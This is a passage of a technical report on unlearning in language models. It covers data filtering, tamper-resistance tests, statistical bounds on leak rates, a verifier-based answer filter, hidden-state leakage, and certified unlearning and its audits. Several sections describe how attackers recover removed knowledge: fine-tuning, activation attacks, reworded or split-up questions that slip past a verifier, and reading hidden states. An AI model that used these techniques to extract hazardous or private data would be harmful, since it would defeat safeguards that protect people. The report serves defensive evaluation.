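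Testers need a lower limit on the number of steps recovery takes, but experiments mainly provide evidence for an upper limit. A successful attack with 100 steps proves that recovery takes at most 100 steps, but a failed attack with 10,000 steps does not prove that recovery takes more than 10,000, because another attack might have succeeded sooner. O'Brien and colleagues say that different tampering attacks would probably get more out of their own models. Any stated minimum therefore applies only to the types of attack tested, and it may fall as methods improve.

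In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that hazardous knowledge instead calls for "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and that no method in their survey reliably achieves it. Equivalence would rule out hidden knowledge from the forget set, but it would not establish that the model is safe. If a model can be taught a subject in a day, even one that starts with no knowledge of it offers only about a day's protection. For hazardous knowledge, it seems better to guarantee how much effort it would take to teach the model the subject.

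### Filtering the data and distilling a new model

The simplest way to build a model without certain knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered data. Software flagged documents containing several terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

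The filtered models scored at chance when the tester compared the answers separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored slightly higher than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, even though the unfiltered models had been trained on the hazardous material. This is further evidence that a very low multiple-choice score can come from disruption rather than a lack of knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted tampering much better. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could. Training on unrelated text did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge. An attack on their internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when each answer was scored separately. The researchers suspect that the gain came from general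 tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand. They expect suitable data to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into collecting such data affects an attack's success. The compute part of their bound is therefore low and fairly well measured, but the data part is mostly an estimate.

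Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information that a user or a search tool supplies. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passages. The experiments used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and tested dangerous knowledge only through multiple-choice proxies. In related research, filtering out toxic text did not make models reliably less toxic, perhaps because producing toxic text does not require specialised knowledge.

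Filtering also doesn't help with a model that already exists, but distillation might. It trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first. If the first model no longer expresses the hazardous knowledge, a student that starts with random weights has little chance to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that used filtered data and produced students that resisted relearning. It covered models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Fan and colleagues describe the students as partly noised, so they may not have started with fully random weights. If a student inherits some of the original weights, a developer has to show that the noise destroyed whatever knowledge those weights stored.

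Filtering currently supports a stronger claim than distillation, because its tests were larger and the developer can point to documents that never entered training. That claim still depends on the filter having caught the hazardous documents. Distillation would be more convenient for a company that discovers a problem late, but its evidence comes from much smaller models and much weaker attacks.

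O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how they tested the result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model's resistance to tampering is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability altogether, and so could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. An outsider can't weigh that evidence without knowing which attacks the developer tried and what resources it put into them.

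## Statistical bounds on how often a model leaks

Most of the leakage figures so far come from a single answer to each prompt. In everyday use, a chatbot samples its answers, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different replies. Many benchmarks instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so always gives the same answer. Suppose the chatbot usually says it doesn't know where the woman lives but gives her street in one reply out of 200. Greedy decoding would probably never show this, and one sampled answer would miss it 99.5% of the time.

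Two settings control the randomness. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability, so at a top-p of 0.9 the software never picks the least probable tokens, which together hold roughly a tenth of the probability.

### An upper bound from clean answers

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed putting an upper limit on the leak rate. The tester sends the same prompt n times, marks each answer as leaking or clean, and counts the leaks, S. Each answer leaks with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value of p that satisfies

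Σ (from i = 0 to S) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing S leaks or fewer. At any higher leak rate, so few leaks would be even less likely, so the tester can rule out those rates with confidence 1 − α. If all n answers are clean, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = α, and the bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/n),

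or about 3/n at 95% confidence.

| Clean answers, no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in a million such queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean answers in a row are therefore compatible with a leak rate as high as about 3,000 per million queries. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The 95% confidence level means that a tester who used this method many times would set the bound too low at most one time in 20.

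Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to the model from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. With their usual 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, a bound of 10% requires about 80 actual leaks, so a small sample does not explain the high bounds. Some keywords may have turned up by chance, and the study gives no count for a model that had never read the books.

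Many metrics, such as ROUGE, give partial credit. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above any chosen level x. They take the share of sampled answers that scored above x and add a margin:

P(score > x) ≤ observed share above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The margin comes from a 1956 theorem on how far the observed distribution of a sample can differ from the true one. The theorem holds for every level x at once, so the tester can look at the scores before choosing a level, but this flexibility makes the bound looser. With 1,000 answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so even a sample with no leaks gives a bound of 3.9%, compared with 0.3% for a simple count. The margin shrinks only as 1/√n. A tester who fixes the level in advance can treat each score as a yes or no and use the binomial bound instead.

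If a tester computes 95% bounds for 400 questions, an average of up to 20 could be too low by chance. To be 95% confident that all 400 bounds hold, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. For a question with no leaks in 1,000 answers, this raises the bound on the leak rate from 0.3% to 0.9%.

### The prompts and settings behind the number

"A million such queries" means sending the tested prompt a million times to the same model with the same settings. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse fixed inputs and cannot cover every input. A bound for a plain question therefore does not apply to hostile versions of it, which leaked far more often in the study by Rybak and colleagues.

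How often a model leaks also depends on the sampling settings. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model unlearned with NPO is asked about a fictional TOFU author born in Tel Aviv. At a top-p of 0.2, even the most revealing of 128 answers gave a wrong name. At a top-p of 1.0 and the same low temperature, at least one of the 128 gave the right name. Scholten and colleagues sampled at a top-p of 0.9, so their bounds do not carry over to a service that lets users choose 1.0.

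A company could draw its test prompts at random from real traffic, but the bound would then cover only the average query, which can hide a leak about one person. To address rare prompts, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a small test is to produce the unwanted output, fits a line to the ten highest results, and extends it to the number of queries expected in use. The resulting forecast depends on the line continuing, and with only ten points it is sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

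*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Its better method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. It worked on small models and required a formal description of the input distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but the event is still a single output token, whereas a model could disclose an address in many different wordings.

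Someone who can read the model's token probabilities can multiply them along a sentence to get the exact chance that the model produces that sentence after a given prompt, however small. Other wordings could leak the same information, so this probability is a lower bound on the leak rate, whereas samples without leaks give an upper bound.

### Leakage over repeated attempts

A person who wants the address can press the button again. Reisizadeh and colleagues defined leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing answer among k answers to the same question. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, with probability p, then

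leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a leak rate of 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% in eight attempts and 72% in 128. For n independent attempts at leak rate p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise the earlier framework for assessing answers one at a time, but the binomial bound also covers repeated attempts if one puts the upper limit for p into this formula. An upper limit of 0.3% allows up to a 32% chance of at least one leak in 128 answers.

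In practice, evaluators sample 200 answers per question and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a leak. This gives an estimate rather than a bound. If all 200 answers are clean, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true leak rate could still be 1.5%. In that case leak@128, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers, would be about 85%. Such errors mostly average out over a whole benchmark, and the standard deviation across 25 repeats of one evaluation was below one percentage point. But 200 answers are too few for a reliable estimate on a single question, such as one asking for a person's address.

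The table gives the TOFU results for a model with about one billion weights and a forget set of 20 authors, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. A second model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average score on questions about the retained authors.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Retained authors |
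|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6 | 51.4 | 76.4 | 37.7 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 | 37.7 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

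Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Results from the reference model, which was retrained without data on the 20 authors, make that harder to accept. It still produced at least one "leak" in 128 answers for 62.2% of the questions, and these must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. At 128 answers, NPO closed about half of the gap between the original model and the reference, and GradDiff closed about a fifth. Some information survived both methods, but much less than the raw percentages suggest.

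Four methods scored below the reference, so they suppressed answers that a model without the data would sometimes give. How methods compare also depends heavily on the number of attempts. LoUK, one of the four, leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single answer, but more often by the 128th.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table, which makes the model's answers less varied so that sampling reveals little beyond the greedy answer. Here it did slightly worse than plain NPO, though this version apparently lacked their second step, which sets the temperature to zero when the model is confident.

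RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, has by far the lowest leakage. In each round, it samples answers to the forget-set questions and adds those that leak to the material to be unlearned. On TOFU, it selected them using the same judge and questions as the final test, so the result partly reflects optimization for that test. For MUSE's news articles, the researchers wrote separate training questions, and RULE's advantage was much smaller. At 128 answers, its leakage was 68%, compared with 79% for BLUR-NPO, 94% for NPO and 97% for the original model.

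An average over single answers can hide these differences. Under NPO, the overall leak rate on TOFU was similar with greedy decoding (19% of questions) and sampling (20.5% of answers). But with sampling, questions that hadn't leaked under greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time, and those that had leaked did so only 62.4% of the time. An early token can determine whether an answer leaks. In one MUSE example, the price of a driving test was £45.50. The model gave the "4" a probability of 18% after the pound sign, but gave the final zero a probability of 86% after "£45.5". Both probabilities are averages over only two leaking answers.

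On WMDP's biology questions, the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU rose with the number of attempts, while the accuracy of one unlearned with NPO stayed at 26%. This rise is weak evidence of leakage, because a model guessing at random among four choices would find the right answer within eight attempts 90% of the time. The models' written answers are better evidence. The RMU model's answers revealed more as sampling became more random, while the NPO model's were gibberish.

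### Checking answers before the user sees them

All of these methods measure leakage after unlearning. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to control leakage while the model is answering, without changing the weights. This report classifies that approach as suppression.

The model drafts an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores from 0 to 10 how well the draft avoids the forbidden subject. If the score reaches a threshold (9 in the experiments), the user receives the draft. Otherwise the model writes another draft, using its earlier drafts and the verifier's objections. If no draft reaches the threshold within a maximum number of attempts, the system returns the one with the highest score.

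Conformal prediction sets that maximum. It is a general technique for choosing a cut-off from past cases so that a stated share of new cases falls within it. The operator takes a calibration set of m queries, lets the system work on each until the verifier accepts a draft, and records how many drafts it needed. For a failure rate of α, the limit is the count that ranks ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration queries and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest count. A new query is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of needing no more drafts than that. The guarantee is

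P(verifier's score ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument requires the calibration queries and the new query to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all the queries are drawn independently from the same distribution. The technique is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the model or the subject.

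A guaranteed failure rate of 10% allows 100,000 failures in a million queries. To guarantee a rate of one in a million, the operator would need about a million calibration queries. The rate is also an average over queries and over possible calibration sets, so if one query in 20 concerned the woman, all of those queries could fail without breaking the guarantee. A stricter calibration in the paper's appendix makes the guarantee hold with high probability for the calibration set in use, but it requires more drafts and still averages over queries.

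The researchers tested two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, on questions about famous people and on WMDP. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4% across 14 combinations of model and dataset, and fell below the 90% target in seven. Most of the shortfalls were small. The largest was on chemistry, where calibration used only about 40 questions, so chance could have shifted the result by several points. The system needed 3 to 20 drafts per question on average, with a maximum set between 13 and 100, and each draft requires a call to both models.

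The headline result is a reduction in unlearning errors of up to 93%. The abstract describes this as an improvement on state-of-the-art methods, but the conclusion describes it as an improvement on the unmodified model, which is much easier to beat. On one dataset of Wikipedia biographies, the reported gain over the best competing method was up to about 46%. Gemini 3 Pro was both verifier and examiner on the questions about people, so the system kept revising until it passed the check by the model that would later grade it. Methods such as NPO did not have this advantage.

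The verifier's instructions for those questions also included the correct answer. A company could supply that answer for a benchmark, but a live service would have to match the woman's address to questions nobody had anticipated.

### Verifier errors and adaptive users

The guarantee applies to answers the verifier accepts, which the woman may not accept. In one example, the model had to say when the first Harry Potter book came out without revealing anything about J. K. Rowling. In its 21st and last draft, it answered that the book came out in the latter half of the 1990s.

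Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive a lower limit on the share of truly acceptable answers when the verifier is sometimes wrong. The limit is (1 − α)(1 − e), where α is the failure rate the operator calibrates for and e is the verifier's error rate. With α at 10% and e at 5%, the limit is 85.5%. To raise it to 90%, the operator would have to calibrate for a failure rate of about 5.3%. If e is more than 10%, no calibration can raise the limit to 90%.

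The formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the answer, and it defines the error rate e over the answers the system finally returns. An operator who measures it on ordinary drafts instead could get a figure that is much too low, because each new draft gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly passes 5% of leaking drafts and the model writes 21 leaking drafts in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 66%, by the same arithmetic as leak@k. Most questions need fewer drafts, and when the researchers flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random, the overall results stayed above the limit. But random flips don't reproduce systematic errors, such as failing to recognise an address written backwards.

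Users who adapt their questions break the assumption of exchangeability. After a refusal, someone may try wording that the calibration set lacked, and that new query no longer comes from the same distribution as the set. Recalibrating on recent hostile queries would help only until users changed their approach again. A binomial bound on a fixed list of prompts has the same problem.

Users can also spread a question over several queries. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can identify one address among a million, and a verifier that scores each reply separately might pass them all. A refusal can also reveal information. One accepted draft mentioned the model's instructions to avoid information about a specific individual, which would reveal to a stranger that the woman was on the list.

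If the verifier rejects the last draft, the system could return a fixed refusal instead. The verifier's scoring guide allows full marks for declining to answer. The operator would then not have to tolerate a 10% failure rate by the verifier's standard, although the verifier would still make errors.

### When the weights still hold the data

Like any output filter, the verifier does not stop someone who holds the weights, and the European Data Protection Board's test of likelihood covers such people too.

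A low leak rate gives limited reassurance even when unlearning has changed the weights. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* that information can remain in a model's hidden state without affecting its answers. The hidden state is the list of numbers into which a language model turns the text so far, and a final layer turns these numbers into a score for each possible next token. Some change in the hidden state may raise every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. No number of sampled answers would reveal information stored this way, but someone who replaces the final layer might still read it. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

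The researchers trained new final layers on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the rest. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, while a new layer attached to an earlier part of the same model gave the correct year, 2005. They found more sensitive content in the hidden states than in the answers on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. However, they do not list a retrained reference among the models they probed, so some of the content may have come from the 80% of questions used to train the new layers.

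Further training had a larger effect. On MUSE, the NPO model's score for reciting the forgotten articles was 56.3 before unlearning and 0.3 after it, then rose to 41.5 after fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. Without the same test on a model retrained without the forget set, it is unclear how much of that rise came from relearning the fine-tuning text. Either way, a bound from sampled answers describes the model only before anyone alters it. Certified unlearning instead tries to bound how well the model can be distinguished from one trained without the data.

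## Certified unlearning and an audit that can refute it

Certified unlearning limits what anyone could learn from an unlearned model by any means, including reading its weights or training it further. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted the definition from differential privacy. As before, Θ′ is the outcome of the unlearning procedure and Θ_R the outcome of training on the retain set alone. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set S of possible models,

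P(Θ′ ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Θ_R ∈ S) + δ and P(Θ_R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Θ′ ∈ S) + δ.

Any property of the final model must be at most e^ε times as probable after unlearning as after retraining, and vice versa, apart from a small allowance δ. Any attack on the weights computes its result from them, so the same bound limits how well it can distinguish unlearning from retraining. A single certificate therefore covers attacks that use hostile prompts, hidden states or relearning.

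The guarantee does not cover everything the woman might want, since a certified model, like the retrained one, may still recite her address from the newspaper article. The definition also assumes that the attacker sees only the unlearned model. Someone who saved a copy of the old model can compare the two, and earlier attacks have used such differences to infer or reconstruct deleted records. A certificate does not require the model to perform well, either. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a company could satisfy the definition by drawing all the weights at random, both before and after the request.

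### What ε and δ allow an attacker

Suppose δ is 0, and a coin toss decides whether an attacker receives the unlearned model or the retrained one. Whatever the attacker finds in the weights can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the best possible accuracy is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The same factor applies to an attacker who starts from a different belief, such as a 1% chance that the woman's record was ever in the training data.

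| ε | Best accuracy at even odds | Highest belief an attacker can reach from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| 50 | Near certainty | Near certainty |

An ε of 0.1 is a strong promise and an ε of 50 is practically none.

The allowance δ matters because it can permit a complete failure. A procedure that returns the original model unchanged once in 100,000 runs, and retrains perfectly in the rest, has an ε of 0 and a δ of 0.00001. A company that used it for 100,000 requests would expect to leave one record fully in place.

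### The relation to differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training, requiring that a model trained with any one record be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without it. Guo and colleagues note that a company that trained this way could leave the model unchanged after a deletion request. But it would have to protect everyone's records from the start, and the noise needed to do so usually reduces accuracy considerably. Certified unlearning has to protect only the records that people ask to remove.

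The difference grows with the size of the forget set. If training guarantees ε for one record, the general rule guarantees only kε for k records, so an ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 10 for a hundred. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With differentially private training, the classifier never got above 20% accuracy in 50 passes through the data, even at an ε of 50. The paper's unlearning method reached 60% at an ε of 1.

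### Certificates for linear models

A linear model makes its prediction from a weighted sum of features. Guo and colleagues worked with convex losses, for which the training error forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a record moves that point slightly. Their method uses the curvature of the bowl to jump close to the new one in a single step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ measures the record's pull on the weights and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining data. For least-squares regression the jump lands exactly on the new lowest point. For most other losses it lands slightly off.

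Even if an approximate method produces a model extremely close to one retrained without a record, anyone who inspects it may still be able to tell that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each weight depends on a single record. If the record was never there, its weight is exactly zero, so a weight of 0.0001 after approximate removal is enough to show that it was. They therefore add a random linear term to the training loss, large enough to mask the error that the removal step leaves behind.

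Each removal adds to that error. The operator keeps a running total and must retrain once it exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

where σ is the size of the random tilt. A larger tilt allows more removals but makes the model less accurate. On photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in exchange for more than 10,000 removals before retraining. The records that took the largest corrections in a test on handwritten digits were oddly shaped ones, so a person with an unusual record would probably use up more of the budget than a typical one.

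In one experiment, they used RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, to turn film reviews into features, then trained a linear classifier on those features to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Removing a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for retraining. But the certificate covered only the classifier, so if the woman's record had been in RoBERTa's own training text, this method could not have removed it.

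### Clipping, noise and rewinding

The training error of a neural network has many low points, and one record can tip training from one towards another. A single jump then gives no guarantee. Koloskova and colleagues instead continue training on the retain set while adding random noise. First they clip the original weights, which means shrinking them if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀. Any two clipped models are at most 2C₀ apart, including the original and one that never saw the forget set. At each further step they clip the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, to a length of C₁ and add fresh noise. Clipping limits how far a step can drive the two models apart, and the noise blurs whatever difference is left. After T steps with learning rate γ, a noise variance of

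σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

is enough for the certificate. A variant clips the whole model at every step. Neither version assumes anything about the shape of the training error or how the company trained the original.

The proof compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, which may be considerably worse than an ordinary retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues therefore finish with ordinary training on the retain set to restore performance. In one run, the 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. The run's settings imply that each step also halved the existing weights, so the original weights' direct contribution shrank by a factor of about a billion.

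The remaining benefit is a better starting point for retraining. With a network of about 20,000 weights and a tenth of the data to forget, the method reached 40% accuracy on a ten-class image task after 10 passes through the data, while retraining from scratch took 18. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 passes with the method and 30 from scratch. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the figures were 32 and 34. The saving tends to be smallest at the accuracy of a well-trained model, where a company would most want it.

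Mu and Klabjan go back in time instead. The company saves a checkpoint K steps before the end of training. When a request arrives, it loads the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retain set and adds noise once at the end. The required noise is proportional to

((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) × (1 + ηL)^K,

where T is the total number of training steps, n the number of records, m the number to forget, η the learning rate and L a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. The expression falls to zero if the company rewinds to the very beginning, which amounts to retraining. Otherwise it grows exponentially with the length of training. If ηL is 0.1, the forget set is small and the company rewinds halfway, it is about 14,000 for 100 steps and about 10⁴¹ for 1,000.

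### The obstacles at the scale of language models

The simplest certified method clips the model's weight vector to a maximum length and adds all the noise at once. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation nearly ten times that maximum. The full noise vector is then about 1,400 times the maximum length for a model with 20,000 weights, and about 300,000 times for one with a billion. Spreading the noise over many steps helps, but Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on the number of weights as a limitation of their method too.

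Other obstacles are specific to each method. Guo and colleagues' jump needs a curvature matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which is 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The proof for rewind-to-delete assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, but developers train language models on small batches. The proof also requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large network.

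Research in 2026 has mainly focused on the noise. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on the clipping method and adds noise to one block of weights at a time. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) is about lowering the amount of noise that a given certificate requires. Progress on noise would not remove the compute needed for the training that follows it.

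Methods that do run on language models offer weaker evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, 2026) tested models with up to eight billion weights for what they call auditability. The provider calculates how much less probable each answer has become since unlearning, and checks whether this score separates the forget set from the retain set. A clear separation shows that the model has changed on the forget set, but it puts no limit on ε. Where the separation was too small, the researchers trained the model further to increase the score itself. Their full system also has the original model draft the answers, and rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns too low a probability. This is suppression, because the weights trained on the woman's record would stay in use.

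### An audit by repeated guessing

A certificate is a mathematical proof, and a proof can fail in practice if its assumptions don't hold or the code contains a mistake. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) designed a test that can catch such failures. Two of the three also helped design the clipping method, one of the methods they audit.

The auditor sets aside a pool of records, divides it into batches, and chooses half of the batches at random. The company trains a model on the retain set plus the chosen batches, then unlearns those batches. The auditor receives only the unlearned model and must identify which batches it was trained on. If unlearning is perfect, a forgotten batch is indistinguishable from one that was never used in training, so the auditor can only guess.

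The auditor first runs the whole procedure many times with known choices to calibrate its guesses. These runs measure the model's typical confidence on each record, both after unlearning the record and when it was never trained on it. In the scored runs, the auditor labels some batches as forgotten and an equal number as never seen, and may abstain on the rest. The overlap score is the number of correct guesses. With six guesses, random guessing gets three right on average.

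Suppose there are six batches, so there are 20 ways to choose three of them. If the procedure has an ε-certificate with δ = 0, the auditor can identify the exact choice with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

The factor of 2 appears because the certificate compares each unlearned model with a reference that saw none of the six batches. Two unlearned models can each differ from that reference by ε in opposite directions, and so differ from each other by 2ε. An auditor who identified the right three batches 90% of the time would have shown that 2ε is at least 5.1, so ε is at least 2.6. The actual calculation also counts partly correct guesses and allows for chance, so that the bound is too high at most 5% of the time.

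### What the audit found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the clipping method and rewind-to-delete on CIFAR-100. They also audited four methods without a valid certificate, on both CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare's plays. For the images, they used two splits, one random and one in which the forget and retain sets contain mostly different classes. For the plays, the pool was the lines of 33 roles, and the model was a small network that predicts text one character at a time.

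| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Reverse training on the forget set, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating the two, several settings | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Curvature-based jump with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Clipping with noise (certified) | About 0 | About 0 | Not tested |

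Rewind-to-delete also had small bounds, though higher than those for clipping. The paper reports that bounds for methods without certificates frequently exceed 50 to 60, but this is true only for images. The highest bound on text was 16.1. With 400 pieces of text and 100 guesses per run, the paper's formula could not have produced a bound above about 34, even for a perfect auditor.

The curvature-based method comes with a certificate, but according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its proof requires a convex training error, which a neural network does not have. A company might easily overlook that condition and advertise the certificate. The most useful result is the bound of 142.5. Adding more noise lowered it to 28.5 and then to 0.2, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 51% to 42% and then to 19%.

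### Why a small bound proves little

A certificate guarantees closeness for every dataset and every forget set, so one counterexample refutes it. A small bound from an audit means only that one auditor found little with one attack on one dataset. For example, reverse training on the forget set scored 0.2 on Shakespeare and around 80 on the images, and no one could have predicted the second score from the first.

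Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured this gap in simple cases where the mathematics is tractable and the auditor can examine the weights. Their audit gave a lower bound on ε of 2.5 for a method with a certified ε of 10, which clips the weights of a linear model and adds noise. The lower bound was 2.3 for a curvature-based method with a certified ε of 100. Either the certified bounds are looser than necessary or the attack misses much of the deleted data's remaining influence, and the audit alone is not enough to determine which.

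The audits of the certified methods were also much less sensitive than the others. They used six batches of 750 images and 100 scored runs. By the paper's formula, even an auditor who guessed correctly every time could have reported an ε of only about 3.2. The audits of the other methods used 4,500 single images and could have reported an ε of up to about 1,000. Two of the certified settings had ε values of 10 and 100,000, so no result of this audit could have refuted them.

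The bound depends heavily on batch size. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the same images into nine batches of 500, their bound for reverse training fell from about 80 to at most 1.3, which makes the method look nearly harmless. They chose large batches for the certified methods because the noise leaves too little signal in small ones. Some evidence supports this choice. When they weakened the clipping method until its certificate no longer held, batches of 100 produced an even lower bound than batches of 750. But they report no audit of a certified method on single images, so the sharp separation in their abstract rests partly on a comparison between two different tests.

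Rewind-to-delete had a further advantage because its original model had learned little that could be forgotten. The method's proof requires training on the whole dataset at every step, which left the original model with only about 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for random guessing.

The large bounds also need careful reading because they describe the whole forget set, which here contained 2,250 images at a time. By the same formula, an auditor needs to get only about two-thirds of 3,000 guesses right to establish an ε of 80. That is a real leak, and it refutes any claim that the method is close to retraining. But an attacker interested in one person would be right about two times in three, and only for the records on which the auditor is most confident. That accuracy is well below the near certainty that an ε of 80 permits for a single record.

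### The auditor's knowledge, the role of δ and the cost

The auditor in this test knows the training and unlearning procedures, the starting weights and the order in which training used the data. Real attackers would rarely know the last two. The test is fair to the certified methods because their proofs hold even against an auditor who knows all this but not the noise. If a method adds no noise, this knowledge leaves almost nothing random. Each choice of batches then leads to practically one set of weights, and anyone who could read the weights exactly could tell the choices apart, so no finite ε could hold. The bounds for those methods are better read as a measure of how much the model's confidence reveals, since the auditor uses only the model's predictions. The definition allows a stronger auditor that also examines the weights.

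The calculation also assumes that δ is 0, while the certificates for clipping and rewinding rely on a type of noise that always requires a δ above 0. Strictly, a large bound would therefore refute a guarantee that these certificates do not provide. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that auditors of differential privacy often fix δ in advance and test only ε. That is difficult here because the correction multiplies δ by the number of possible guesses. With 4,500 single images, this number has almost 2,000 digits, so the test is worthless for any realistic δ. With six batches, there are only 20 possible guesses, and the correction would be tiny for an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001. An audit of the stricter certificates that includes δ therefore looks feasible.

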